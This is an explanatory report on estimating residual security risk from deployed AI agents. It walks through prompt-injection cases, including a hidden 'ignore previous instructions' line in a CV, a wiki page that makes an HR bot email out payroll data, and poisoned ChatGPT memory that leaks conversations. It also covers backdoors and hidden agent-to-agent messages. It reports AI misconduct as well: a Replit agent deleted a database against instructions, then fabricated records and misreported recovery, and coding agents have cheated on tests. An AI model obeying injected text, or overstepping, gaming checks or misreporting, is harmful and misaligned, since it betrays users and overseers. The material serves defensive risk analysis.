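# Bounding residual risk in deployed agentic AI systems

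## What residual risk means for an AI agent

Residual risk is the risk that remains once an organisation's safeguards are in place. Seat belts make deaths in car crashes rarer, for example, but some people who wear them still die, and that is part of the residual risk of driving. Nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent fully secure, so an organisation that runs one carries some risk whatever safeguards it uses. It has to estimate how large that risk is and decide whether to accept it.

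### Agents and controls

An AI agent is a system in which a generative model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as email, code execution or payments. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which works by continuing the text it receives. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) uses almost the same definition, describing an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software", the ordinary code that equips the model with tools. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six national cyber agencies, adds that agents usually also have outside data sources, a memory, and planning routines that let them pursue a loosely specified goal without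 a person involved at each step.

A person decides what to do with a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent may act on its own mistake, for example by sending an email, before anyone checks it.

A control is any measure that reduces the chance of a security failure or the harm it causes. In its request, NIST groups the controls for agents by where they act. Some act in the model itself, such as training it to resist malicious instructions. Others act in the surrounding system, such as limits on which tools the agent can use, and others depend on people, such as human approval of consequential actions. Controls can also be grouped by whether they reduce the chance of a failure or the harm. A filter that catches malicious emails reduces the chance. A cap on the size of each payment reduces the harm without changing the chance. An alarm also reduces the harm, but only if somebody responds before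 the money is gone.

A control that worked for human staff may be less effective for an agent, and occasionally it does harm. Ariel Fogel, a security researcher at Pillar Security, gave an example in a conference talk covered by Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026). Some organisations keep an allow-list of commands that may run without further checks. In some attacks, the list helped the attacker because it already included the commands the attack needed. The number of controls is therefore a poor guide to the risk that remains.

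### Inherent and residual risk

Inherent risk is the risk before any controls are applied, and residual risk is what remains with the controls in place. The difference between them is how much the controls reduce the risk. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) takes both terms from COSO, a committee that publishes guidance on risk for companies and public bodies.

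The definition of inherent risk is hard to apply because its baseline is ambiguous. NIST's template for a risk register (the list in which an organisation records its risks) describes likelihood as the probability before any risk response, but the next sentence includes the effect of key controls already working. Agents make the ambiguity worse because a commercial model arrives with some resistance to attack trained into it, and the customer cannot remove that resistance to measure the risk without it. Inherent risk for an agent is therefore mostly a reference figure, and anyone who quotes it should say which controls they assumed were absent. Residual risk is easier to define because it describes the running system.

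### Indirect prompt injection

An indirect prompt injection attack hides instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The attacker needs only a way to place text where the agent will read it, not access to the agent.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a short example. A recruiter's software prompts a language model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, then pastes in the CV. One candidate has added hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model follows that text, it is treating data as a command.

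The weakness comes from how a language model processes text. The model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and the candidate's CV as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes which token is likely to come next. No step in that computation separates commands from material to work on. Developers add labels that mark where each passage came from, and they train models to give some sources priority. But the labels are part of the same sequence, and how strongly they influence the output depends on training. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured the internal states of language models and found that the models infer who is speaking from how a passage sounds, even when its label contradicts this.

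Early evidence suggested that a bigger model would not solve the problem of separating instructions from data. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) compared nine models, from small open ones to GPT-4, and found that the larger or better ones were not more reliable at it. None had a dedicated mechanism for keeping instructions and data apart. Those models are old now, so the exact scores matter less than the missing mechanism.

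Some researchers are trying to build a model that reliably separates instructions from data. An ordinary model converts a word into the same list of numbers whether the word belongs to an instruction or to data. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes an architecture that rotates the numbers for data, so that the two differ from the start, and it reports better separation. The separation is still imperfect, and an attacker needs only the cases where it fails. It is fair to say that current models cannot reliably tell instructions from data, but nobody has proved that this must be true of every future design.

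In the recruiter's case, the harm is limited to an undeserved interview, but an agent can do whatever harm its tools allow. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* calls indirect prompt injection "agent hijacking" when it causes an agent to take unintended, harmful actions. David C suggests estimating the danger by imagining that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools and considering the worst they could do.

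### Unsolved problems and patchable flaws

Many security holes can be closed completely. One of the best known is SQL injection, which the title of David C's article refers to. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A carelessly built website pastes whatever a visitor types into an SQL command, so a visitor can type a command of their own. A parameterised query fixes this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command.

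Prompt injection has no fix equivalent to the one for SQL injection. A developer can block the phrase "ignore previous instructions", but an attacker can always find another wording. David C concludes that the risk may never go away as the risk from SQL injection can, and that buyers should beware of any product that claims to "stop" it.

An unsolved problem is a class of failure for which no known defence holds up against an attacker who adapts to it, whereas a patchable flaw is a specific mistake with a specific repair. The same agent can have both. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a customer-support AI agent that checks its permissions only at start-up and keeps using the stored result after an attacker has taken over one of its components. Checking permissions at every request fixes that flaw, but it doesn't protect the agent against instructions hidden in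 a customer's support ticket.

Once a company has fixed the stored permissions and checked the fix, it can remove that risk from its calculation, but prompt injection stays in the calculation for every year the agent runs. Even a flaw that can be fixed may remain unfixed for years. Attackers have known about SQL injection since the 1990s, and David C says the attacks peaked only around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them.

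*Securing AI Agent Systems*, the Technology Policy Institute's review of replies to NIST's request for information, found that respondents agreed indirect prompt injection was the top threat and judged defences inside the model insufficient. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, by NIST staff (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), reports wide agreement both that agents bring novel threats and that established security practice still applies once adapted. Both reviews summarise the opinions of people who chose to respond, including companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. These opinions are good evidence of what practitioners worry about, but they do not include a figure for how often attacks succeed.

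### The basic formula

NIST's general formula for the size of a risk multiplies the loss, if the event happens, by the probability that it happens. An agent may face many attacks in a year, so it is more useful to split the probability in two:

**expected yearly loss = attack attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds despite the controls × loss per success**

The expected loss is E = N × p × L, where N is the expected number of attempts, p is the average success rate over the attacks the agent actually meets, and L is the average loss over the attacks that succeed. With these definitions, the formula holds exactly for averages. Errors arise when the numbers describe different sets of attacks, for instance when p comes from a test with crude attacks and L from the most skilful thefts on record.

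N and p must also refer to the same unit. If N is the number of emails, p must be the chance that a single email succeeds, not the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a hundred tries. Success also has to be defined. For a payment agent, the natural definition is that the attack causes money to leave the company, which requires it to get past the model, the filters and any person who approves payments.

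Each factor needs a different kind of evidence. For the number of attempts, a company can easily count the outside messages its agent reads, but the share that carry attacks is harder to estimate. To estimate it, the company can inspect a random sample by hand, study what its filters catch and ask similar organisations what they see. Filter logs alone give too low a figure because they omit undetected attacks. Published threat reports are of limited help because, as the joint guidance describes it, threat intelligence on agents is immature and covers some kinds of attack poorly.

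Estimating the probability that an attack succeeds requires testing the whole system, with all controls on, against attackers who adapt to them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that current evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reproduce real conditions. Logs from live use also help. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, so failed tool calls in the logs may be early signs of one.

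The evidence for the loss is mostly financial and includes the sums the agent can move, the cost of investigation and recovery, contract penalties, and lost customers. NIST insists on counting secondary losses of this sort, because omitting them understates the risk and can misdirect the response. It also prefers numbers to labels such as "high" and "medium" where data allow, but acknowledges that a numerical analysis is only as good as its inputs. Errors in the three factors multiply, so if each factor is twice as large as the company believes, the expected loss is eight times as large.

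The formula covers only attacks. NIST's request also lists models with deliberately planted backdoors and untampered models that behave harmfully as sources of risk. The joint guidance gives an example of the second kind, in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid reboots. A similar formula would work for such behaviour, with the number of tasks replacing the number of attacks, but the evidence would have to come from other tests.

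### A running example

In this invented example, a company uses an agent to deal with suppliers. The agent reads their emails, looks up records, sends replies and proposes payments. Each year it reads 120,000 emails from outside the company, of which 60 (1 in 2,000) carry an attack. A successful attack costs the company $200,000, including secondary losses.

NIST advises writing a risk down as cause and effect, since a statement like "I'm worried about floods" is too vague to analyze. This company might write that if an email that appears to come from a supplier contains hidden instructions, the agent could propose a payment to an attacker's account, and the company could lose the money and the staff time spent on recovery.

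The set-up resembles a scenario in the joint guidance, where a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow can change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out the actions. The invented agent has less power because it only proposes payments. Even so, the six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and a cautious reader of that advice would keep agents away from payments altogether.

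The expected yearly loss is 60 × p × $200,000, or $12 million × p, where the success probability p is still unknown. The values of p below only illustrate how much the expected loss depends on it.

| Success probability per attack | Expected successes per year | Chance of at least one success in a year | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 100% | $12,000,000 |
| 10% | 6 | 99.8% | $1,200,000 |
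| 1% | 0.6 | 45% | $120,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.06 | 6% | $12,000 |

The third column assumes exactly 60 attacks that succeed or fail independently, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^60. Real attackers who find a message that works will probably send it again, which would cluster the successes. For the same average loss, the company would then have more years with no loss and some much worse years. Even with independent attacks, at a success probability of 1%, the company loses nothing in a little over half of all years and $200,000 or more in the rest, so no year's loss equals the expected $120,000.

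### Estimate, upper bound and acceptance threshold

Suppose the company's testers send the agent 20 attacks and all of them fail. Estimating p from these results gives zero, and therefore an estimated loss of zero, but the true values could be much higher. An agent that falls for 5% of attacks would still resist all 20 more than a third of the time, and at that rate the expected loss is $600,000 a year.

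An upper bound is a value that the risk is shown not to exceed, at a stated confidence and under stated assumptions. Even before testing, the company has an upper bound of $12 million a year on its expected loss, because attacks cannot succeed more than 100% of the time. That bound is too high to be of much use, and testing can lower it by bounding p. But a bound on the loss also requires bounds on N and L. If the agent meets 120 attacks a year instead of 60, the $12 million figure is wrong, however carefully the company has tested the agent.

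The acceptance threshold is the level of risk that the organisation is prepared to carry, which it chooses rather than measures. Laws and regulators can restrict this choice. NIST distinguishes risk appetite, the broad amount and type of risk that senior leaders will take on, from risk tolerance, which is narrower and easier to check. In its example, the appetite is that email should work for the large majority of the day, and the matching tolerance is that email should never be down for more than five minutes in core hours. COSO calls the level an organisation aims for "target residual risk", and the actual residual risk should be no higher.

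A company that wants assurance should compare the upper bound with its threshold. If only the estimate is below the threshold, the true risk may well be above it. The company can then gather more evidence, strengthen its controls or give the agent less to do. It may also find that no affordable combination of these lowers the bound enough. In that case, David C suggests that the task may not be a good use for a language model.

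## Which security problems remain unsolved, and how they are listed

The formula for expected loss covers only the attacks someone thought to include, so a company needs a list of the ways its agent can fail before it estimates the loss. An inventory is a maintained list of unsolved problems, with the state of the defences and the evidence for each. A company can start from the lists that several organisations and researchers have published for agents in general, but it has to work out which entries apply to its own agent and how well its controls deal with them.

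### Compiling an inventory

The company divides the system into parts, lists the attacks on each part, matches the attacks to defences, grades each defence by the evidence that it works, and records the risks that remain.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides an agent into seven layers: the trained model, its planning, its memory, its tools, its dealings with other agents, the outside components it relies on, and governance, which includes logs and accountability. Chu separates the layers because a control that reads only one cannot detect an attack that stays inside another. An email filter, for instance, does not inspect the software packages that a developer installs. Chu offers a proof, but the result follows almost directly from the definitions, and real attacks often cross several layers, which gives more than one control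 a chance to catch them. The division is still useful because a company that has to name a control for every layer will see where it has none.

The list of attacks should record when the harm appears as well as how the attack works. Chu distinguishes harm that occurs immediately, later in the same session, in a later session, or with no fixed delay, such as from a backdoor in the model that stays inactive until triggered. A tester who clears the agent's memory after every session will never see harm carried over from an earlier one, and will see a backdoor's effects only if a test contains its trigger.

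Chu matched attacks with defences by placing 116 research papers on a grid of seven layers and four delays. Seven of the 28 cells contained no published defence, and three of those seven contained documented attacks. Those three belong in any inventory of unsolved problems. The other four are harder to interpret, because attacks there may be impossible, or nobody may have looked for them.

A published defence may be weak, so the company has to grade the evidence. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) discusses a detector called DataSentinel. It gives a second language model a secret key and tells it to return the key after processing a suspect text. If the text contains hidden instructions, the second model tends to follow them and fails to return the key, which reveals the attack. The detector was nearly perfect against existing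 attacks. But the key sits in the same sequence of text as the attacker's message, so an attacker who knows the method can write instructions that get the key returned and still carry out the attack.

A simple scale, from weakest to strongest, would be:

- an argument that the defence should work, without tests
- tests against a fixed set of known attacks
- tests against attackers who adapt to the defence
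- ordinary code that enforces a rule whatever the model outputs

The top grade applies only to what the rule forbids, and it depends on who writes the rule. Progent, a language for stating which tool calls an agent may make, cut the attack success rate from 41.2% to 2.2% in one benchmark result that Christodorescu and colleagues cite. Enforcement is firm if a person writes the rules. But Progent can also have a language model write them from the task description, and then an attacker may be able to influence the rules.

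In the last step, the company sends patchable flaws to whoever will fix them and adds the unsolved problems to the inventory. A complete entry for the payment agent might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Problem | Instructions hidden in an email that appears to come from a supplier |
| Part of the system | The model, reached through the mailbox |
| What the attacker needs | The agent's email address |
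| Harm | The agent proposes a payment to the attacker's account and a person approves it; about $200,000 per success |
| Exposure | About 60 attacks a year among 120,000 outside emails |
| Control: model's training | Best effort; no guarantee against attackers who adapt |
| Control: email filter | Catches known wordings; untested against attackers who adapt |
| Control: human approval | Ordinary code blocks every payment that lacks approval; nobody has measured how often approvers notice a false one |
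| Test results | 20 attacks, no successes; too few to rule out a success rate of 5% |
| What is left | An unknown success probability; also emails that give false bank details and contain no instruction |
| Status | Unsolved |
| Owner and review | Head of payments; review every six months and after any change to the model, tools or filter |

The entry gives two of the formula's three factors and shows that the company still lacks the third, the success probability. It also shows that human approval, which appears to be the strongest control, combines a firm rule with an unmeasured human judgement.

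### Where the public inventories come from

The people who compiled the public inventories started from different material, and each kind of material has its own blind spots.

NIST set its own categories before asking for opinions in January 2026. Its request covered only agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, and only risks that come from the machine-learning model. It excluded ordinary software flaws, chatbots, and people who use agents to carry out cyberattacks. The Technology Policy Institute counted more than 80 substantive replies, which went well beyond NIST's categories into agent identity, logging and the origin of data. According to NIST's summary, by Riggs and colleagues, respondents widely saw security concerns as a barrier to adopting agents. Some respondents sell what they recommend. Okta, an identity-management company, asked for "first-class digital identities"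 for agents, and the Technology Policy Institute notes that several firms want their own approach to identity to become the foundation. The replies are a good source of candidates for a list of unsolved problems, but how often a problem appears in them depends partly on who had a reason to write.

*Securing Agentic AI*, a discussion paper from Singapore and the research organisation FAR.AI, also draws on practitioners, through a survey of government agencies and businesses about how they use agents. It reviews existing frameworks and lists the problems they leave open. This approach revealed difficulties that an attack researcher might ignore, such as the large number of security recommendations and the lack of guidance on which ones apply to a given use. The paper collects other people's defences but does not test them.

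Christodorescu and colleagues started from 11 demonstrated attacks on commercial products. For each attack, they identified the established security principle it violated and considered which defence would have stopped it. Where no reliable defence existed, they described an open problem, for a total of six. Three are mechanisms that would help soon: separating instructions from data, limiting access, and controlling where information flows. The other three are longer-term research topics: how to get guarantees from unreliable components, how to build security into a model's architecture, and which security principles suit language models at all. All 11 attacks began with hostile content from an outsider, so they could not have revealed an agent that does damage unprompted.

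Chu searched the research literature, found 1,634 records from January 2021 to April 2026, and screened them down to the 116 papers on the grid. Some papers fill more than one cell, so there are 144 placements. Only nine of these concern both the top three layers (other agents, outside components and governance) and harm that appears after the session ends. Chu derives five research gaps from such sparsely studied areas, orders them by which must close before others can, and separates engineering tasks from fundamental problems. A count of papers cannot establish Chu's claim that the most severe threats fall in the area with only nine placements. One person assigned all the papers to cells, and the search excluded vendors' security advisories and talks at hacker conferences, where practitioners often publish first.

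The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community of security practitioners, bases its *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* on public records of failures. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, the 2025 edition catalogued plausible threats, whereas the 2026 edition catalogues registered software flaws, vendors' advisories and breach reports. Of the 53 projects that OWASP tracks, 28 are coding agents. Popular open projects attract researchers who publish what they find, so many advisories may reflect close scrutiny as well as poor security. A company's private payment agent has no public repository where anyone would post an advisory.

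The overlap among these lists is some evidence that the shared entries are real problems, since opinions, papers and incident records are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. Five independent lists would be stronger evidence, but the compilers of these lists read one another's work. For example, *Securing Agentic AI* draws on earlier OWASP and NIST documents, and Chu compares the seven layers with OWASP's categories.

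### Separating instructions from data

Christodorescu and colleagues explain that forbidding an agent to obey text marked as data, as a defense against indirect prompt injection, would make the agent much less useful, even if the model could follow the rule perfectly. Agents have to learn from what they read. A tool's manual is outside text that tells the agent what to do, and someone who asks for a summary of a bug report may be glad if the agent follows a link to a related one.

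The rule would also miss some attacks, since data can mislead the agent without containing a command. If a tool's description contains a poisoned usage example, the agent may copy the example's settings into its own calls. An email to the payment agent could state new bank details for a real supplier and contain no command. The agent is supposed to act on such emails, so they must be able to influence its actions.

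Training a model to prioritise some sources over others helps only if the model recognises instructions inside the data, and it can get this wrong. Images, audio and video make recognition harder because they can also contain instructions. An attacker can also use an optimisation program to search for inputs the model will misread.

The best partial defence is ordinary code outside the model that blocks forbidden actions. The Technology Policy Institute reports that Perplexity, Elastic and CrowdStrike all told NIST that an agent needs at least one such layer. This code can stop a payment above a limit, but it cannot verify that a permitted payment is going to the right account if the only evidence is an email, so the problem remains unsolved. Researchers also lack an agreed, precise definition of separation, so nobody can prove that a model achieves it.

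### Delegated authority and agent identity

An attacker who controls an agent gains whatever authority the agent has been given. *Securing Agentic AI* gives the example of an HR chatbot that reads the company wiki. An attacker adds hidden instructions to a page about setting up laptops, directing the bot to email out last month's payroll file when somebody asks about payroll. An employee then asks how to check a payslip, and the bot sends the file. No firewall stops the email, because the bot uses a legitimate email tool with valid credentials.

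Security engineers limit such damage through least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its job requires. A phone app's developer can list its permissions in advance because the app has a fixed job, but an agent's job changes with each request. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user tells an agent to comment on issue 745 on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. For this task, the agent needs only to write in one comment box on the site. When the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs to read the issue but no longer needs to write.

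Working out the right permissions for each request is an unsolved problem. The user may know nothing about security. A language model could infer the permissions from the conversation, but by the second request the conversation may contain an attacker's text. Clearing the conversation first is safe, but it discards the work so far.

Some information needs protection even after the agent has legitimate access to it. A payment agent, for example, must know suppliers' bank details but must not email them to a stranger. Ordinary software can handle this with information-flow control, which labels data and tracks where it goes. With a language model, nobody can reliably tell which inputs shaped which part of the output, so the output has to carry the labels of everything the model read. Before long every piece of data carries every label, and the labels no longer distinguish sensitive data from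 the rest.

Many replies to NIST focused on identity, and a large group of respondents wants every agent to have its own verifiable credentials, narrow permissions, and a mechanism for revoking them at machine speed. They regard NIST's existing guidelines on digital identity as the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Ariel Fogel, the researcher whose talk Infosecurity Magazine covered, also recommends credentials that expire quickly. Narrow, short-lived credentials are probably the best defence available, since they limit what a hijacked agent can reach and for how long. They would also help an investigator distinguish the agent's actions from an employee's. But they would not have protected the payroll file if emailing files was part of the bot's job, because a hijacked agent uses genuine credentials.

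### Poisoned long-term memory

Many agents store notes for later sessions. If an attacker gets a false note into the store, the agent may act on it long after the attacker's message is gone.

Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack of this kind on the ChatGPT app for Mac. A malicious document or website planted instructions in the app's "Memories" feature. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose web address contained their text. The user did not have to open the document or website again.

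Such attacks are hard to notice because storing and reading a note are both normal events. As Chu points out, no single session contains evidence of both the planting and the harm. Planting can also be easy. Chu cites MINJA, an attack that uses only ordinary queries and has an injection success rate of 98.2%. That rate measures how often the planting worked, not how often harm followed.

The best partial defence is to have a person approve each note before the agent saves it, and to record the note's source so that the company can delete everything from a bad one. But a person who approves dozens of harmless notes may approve a false one by mistake. Automatic checks would have to recognise malicious meaning in ordinary language, which raises the same difficulty of separating instructions from data. The fix for the ChatGPT attack added a check on which web addresses the app will contact. This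 makes it harder for stolen text to get out, but a false note inside the system can still influence the agent.

Memory attacks also complicate the risk formula, because one successful attack could cause several losses. If an email puts a false account number into the payment agent's notes on suppliers, the company might pay several invoices to that account before anyone complains. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey tests attacks that cross from one session to another, so a company has little published evidence for its estimate.

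### Tools and components from outside suppliers

Few companies build a whole agent themselves. Most buy the model, install free software packages, and connect the agent to outside tools, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. Industry groups told NIST that agents are especially risky because of these connections to outside databases and equipment, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

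An outside tool can carry an attack on an agent in its code or in its description. The agent reads the description to learn how to use the tool, so a dishonest supplier can hide instructions there. Help Net Security describes a case of malicious code in which a package called postmark-mcp built up a reputation over fifteen harmless versions before its publisher added a single line that leaked data.

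For ordinary code, a company can keep a list of its components, verify digital signatures, and delay updates until someone has checked them. These measures help when a criminal tampers with an honest supplier's package. They would have done much less against postmark-mcp, because a signature proves who published a version and that nobody altered it afterwards, not that the publisher is honest. Frequent releases also make inspection harder. Seven of the projects in OWASP's survey release updates at least daily, and one averaged a release every eight hours.

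Models themselves are harder to secure because someone with access to the training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Chu cites experiments in which standard safety training failed to remove such backdoors. Testers cannot try every trigger, so passing a test gives limited assurance. The problem remains open mainly because of these backdoors. Much of the rest is conventional supply-chain security, which is difficult but familiar.

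### Interactions among agents

In some systems, one agent splits a job among others. An agent often trusts a message from another agent because of the sender's role, so an attacker who takes over one agent can spread hidden instructions through messages that look like normal work. Agents may also cause harm together even when each stays within its permissions.

This problem could arise if the company added a second agent to check the payment agent's proposals. The second agent's opinion might not be independent. If it reads the same supplier's email, the same hidden text could mislead both agents. If it reads only the payment agent's summary, a hijacked payment agent would control what it sees.

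Authentication and signed messages are the most developed defences here. They prevent an outsider from impersonating an agent, but do not reveal whether an attacker has taken control of a genuine one. Isolating agents from one another limits how far an attack spreads, but isolating them too strictly removes the benefit of having several.

There is less evidence about the risks of interacting agents than about prompt injection. Chu lists research on agents that could coordinate through messages hidden in innocent-looking text, but showing that this is possible does not show how often it would happen in a business. More agents can also be an advantage. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, mentions opportunities for defenders alongside the new risks in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026). An inventory should list this problem as open and poorly measured,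 without assuming that it is the largest.

### Detecting, attributing and undoing harmful actions

A hijacked agent might use only its permitted tools, so each action can look normal in the logs. Investigators cannot always replay what happened, because the same input may produce a different action the next time and the agent's memory may have changed since. *Securing Agentic AI* warns that it can be nearly impossible to tell a malicious takeover from the agent's own harmless behaviour, because part of the model's reasoning is opaque.

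A company may be unable to tell whether an attacker caused a false payment or the agent made a mistake. If an attacker caused it, the company needs to find the hostile email and check for others, but searching the mailbox will not help if the agent made a mistake. Without knowing the cause, the company also cannot count successful attacks accurately, which makes its estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds less accurate.

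Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that US federal definitions of a security incident do not fit harm caused by an agent that had permission to act. An organisation that follows these definitions might leave such harm out of its incident records.

A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it cannot undo an email that someone has already read. Elastic, a search and monitoring software company, proposed to NIST a system that learns how agents normally behave, isolates a suspicious one and reverses its actions before the harm spreads. *Securing Agentic AI* describes containment and rollback procedures as still at an early stage, with no agreed way to measure in real time how much damage an agent could do. For payments, a waiting period between approval and transfer may be the most useful measure, because the company can still cancel the payment during that time. The delay helps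 only if somebody notices the problem in time, and detection remains unsolved.

### Agents that exceed their authority without an attack

In 2025, a coding assistant from Replit deleted a live database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. It then fabricated thousands of records and falsely reported that nobody could restore the old data. Help Net Security recounts the case from a report by OWASP, which found that no attacker was involved.

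Such failures can happen because an agent misinterprets a request or because its training rewarded the wrong behaviour. Some coding agents, for instance, have tried to pass a test by cheating instead of writing the program the user wanted. Chu adds a slower kind of failure, in which an agent's behaviour shifts gradually and no single event explains the change. Detecting that would require comparing the agent's behaviour over hundreds of sessions.

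Permission limits are the best partial defence because they work whatever the cause. An assistant without permission to delete the database could not have deleted it, whether through an error or prompt injection. OWASP concludes that separate safety and security teams no longer make sense for agents that act on live data.

Limits on an agent's permissions leave a large gap, because the agent can still do harm within them. A payment agent, for example, could misread an invoice and propose ten times the correct sum. Better training may make such errors rarer, but no training method guarantees that an agent will pursue the intended goal in every situation. Using a second agent as a guard has the same weakness. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that an agent that helps enforce a security policy may itself find ways around it.

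### Where the inventories disagree

The compilers agree that current models offer no guarantee against prompt injection, but they differ on whether it can be fixed. *Securing Agentic AI* says that existing measures reduce the risk but never eliminate it, and that research on better ones continues. Christodorescu and colleagues leave open whether anyone can build a model that provably separates instructions from data. They consider firm guarantees from an unreliable component "perhaps impossible", and they expect some injection attacks to remain even if separation succeeds. Chu attributes every surveyed attack on the tool layer to agents mistakenly treating the least trusted source as if it had authority. This explanation makes prompt injection sound more like a fault that better design could correct.

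The disagreement hardly matters for this year's risk calculation, because the company will run a current model. It matters more for a ten-year contract or a research budget. Listing a problem as "no known fix", with a date, is safer than listing it as "permanent", because the evidence supports the first status but does not settle whether a fix is possible.

The compilers also disagree about whether older security work offers a precedent. In its reply to NIST, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, wrote that indirect prompt injection has no analogue in conventional security. Christodorescu and colleagues compare it to programs that load new code while running, as a web browser does with the scripts on a page. Browsers manage that risk by confining each script according to the web address it came from. The comparison seems to describe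 the problem well, but the browser's solution depends on knowing a script's origin, and an agent usually has no equally reliable record of where an instruction came from.

A more practical difference is what each list counts as one problem. OWASP (2025) released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with reviewers from Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the Alan Turing Institute. OWASP identifies prompt injection as a factor in six of the ten categories. Christodorescu and colleagues treat separating instructions from data as its own problem, and Chu sorts attacks by the layer where they enter. Because the lists divide problems differently, comparing their lengths reveals little about which compiler found more danger.

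### How lists fail

A list may lack a whole category of problems. For example, a company that copied NIST's scope would leave out stolen passwords, because NIST excluded ordinary software security. A company can reduce this danger by using inventories built from different material and by recording what it chose to exclude, but neither step can show that its list is complete. If the company adds up its bounds on all the listed problems, the total bounds the risk from those problems only.

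Overlapping entries can instead lead a company to overstate its risk by counting the same loss more than once. Suppose the payment company lists prompt injection, misuse of tools and abuse of credentials separately. One malicious email could fit all three. At a success probability of 1%, the expected loss from such emails is $120,000 a year, but an analyst who entered it under each heading would report $360,000. Overlap can also make the company look better protected than it is. Three entries may list three different controls even though all the controls rely on the same model to recognise an attack.

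Uneven detail can mislead readers who count open entries. If an inventory gives "multi-agent risk" a single line and divides prompt injection into a dozen variants, they would conclude that prompt injection is twelve times as important. Broad labels can also hide differences that matter for defence. Chu points to two incidents that share an OWASP label, the postmark-mcp leak and a flaw in GitHub's Copilot coding assistant. The first calls for checks on outside components, and the second for isolating tool output. A reasonable rule is to split an entry when its parts need different controls and to merge entries that share the same attack and controls.

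Even a good inventory goes out of date. Chu's first search, which ended in April 2025, found three papers on memory attacks that cross sessions, and a year later there were six. OWASP has responded by adding a live tracker of incidents and exploits to its 2026 edition, according to Zenity's *AMA Webinar*, a security vendor's announcement. A company's own entries can go out of date faster than the public lists. If a supplier updates the model behind the payment agent the day after testing, the test results in the inventory describe a system the company no longer runs.

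## Measuring how often attacks get through

The inventory entry for the payment agent still lacks the probability that an attack succeeds. The company can estimate this probability by attacking its own agent and counting how often the attacks succeed. The measured success rate depends heavily on who designs the attacks and how many tries they get, so it means little without a description of the test.

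### Running an attack test

A test starts by giving the agent ordinary work. AgentDojo, a public test kit from researchers at ETH Zurich, simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. Each test case pairs a legitimate task from the user with a malicious task hidden in something the agent reads while working. The payment company could build its own cases from past supplier emails, with invoices, complaints and changes of address in realistic proportions.

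The testers then choose the attacker's goals. Each goal has to be specific enough to check, such as a proposed payment to a particular account, and needs its own success rate because an average can hide large differences between attacks. In a January 2025 study, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried to make an agent do five different harmful things and succeeded 57% of the time on average. The agent often ran a malicious script, which was one of the easiest attacks and also one of the most damaging, because it can give an attacker control of the user's computer. The agent much less often stole the user's files and sent a ransom demand.

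The testers also have to decide what to assume the attacker knows. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who can inspect a model's internals, attackers who see the scores it gives to possible outputs, and attackers who see only the final output. A stranger who emails the payment agent may see only its reply, but can often buy access to the underlying model and practise on it in private. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret leaks.

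Testers place the attack text only where an outsider could put it. Each run starts with a clean memory, unless the test is about memory. Testers repeat runs because the same input can produce different actions.

It is easy to check whether an attack succeeded when it leaves a record. For the payment agent, a few lines of code can search the proposed payments for the attacker's account number. When success depends on the meaning of a reply, such as whether it misled the user, testers often use another language model to judge it. Nasr and colleagues found that these models can be fooled too, so they checked their own successful attacks by hand.

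Some harmful actions will occur without any attack, so the testers need a comparison run with clean emails to avoid overstating the attack success rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test without attacks, using workplace tasks that OpenAI made deliberately confusing. Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions was 6.8%, falling to 4.3% when it had instructions about when to ask for approval.

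Finally, the testers record how much useful work the agent still does, because an agent that ignored every email would resist every attack. AgentDojo measures both usefulness and resistance, as Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* page explains. Suppose the payment agent handles 184 of 200 ordinary emails correctly, but only 150 after the company installs a strict filter. Over 120,000 emails a year, the filter would leave staff with about 20,000 more to sort out by hand, which the attack success rate alone wouldn't show.

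### Why fixed attack sets understate the risk

The test that takes the least effort uses a fixed set of attacks written in advance. It is easy to repeat, so it is useful for checking that a new version of an agent is no worse than the last. But it leaves out the new messages a real attacker will write when one fails.

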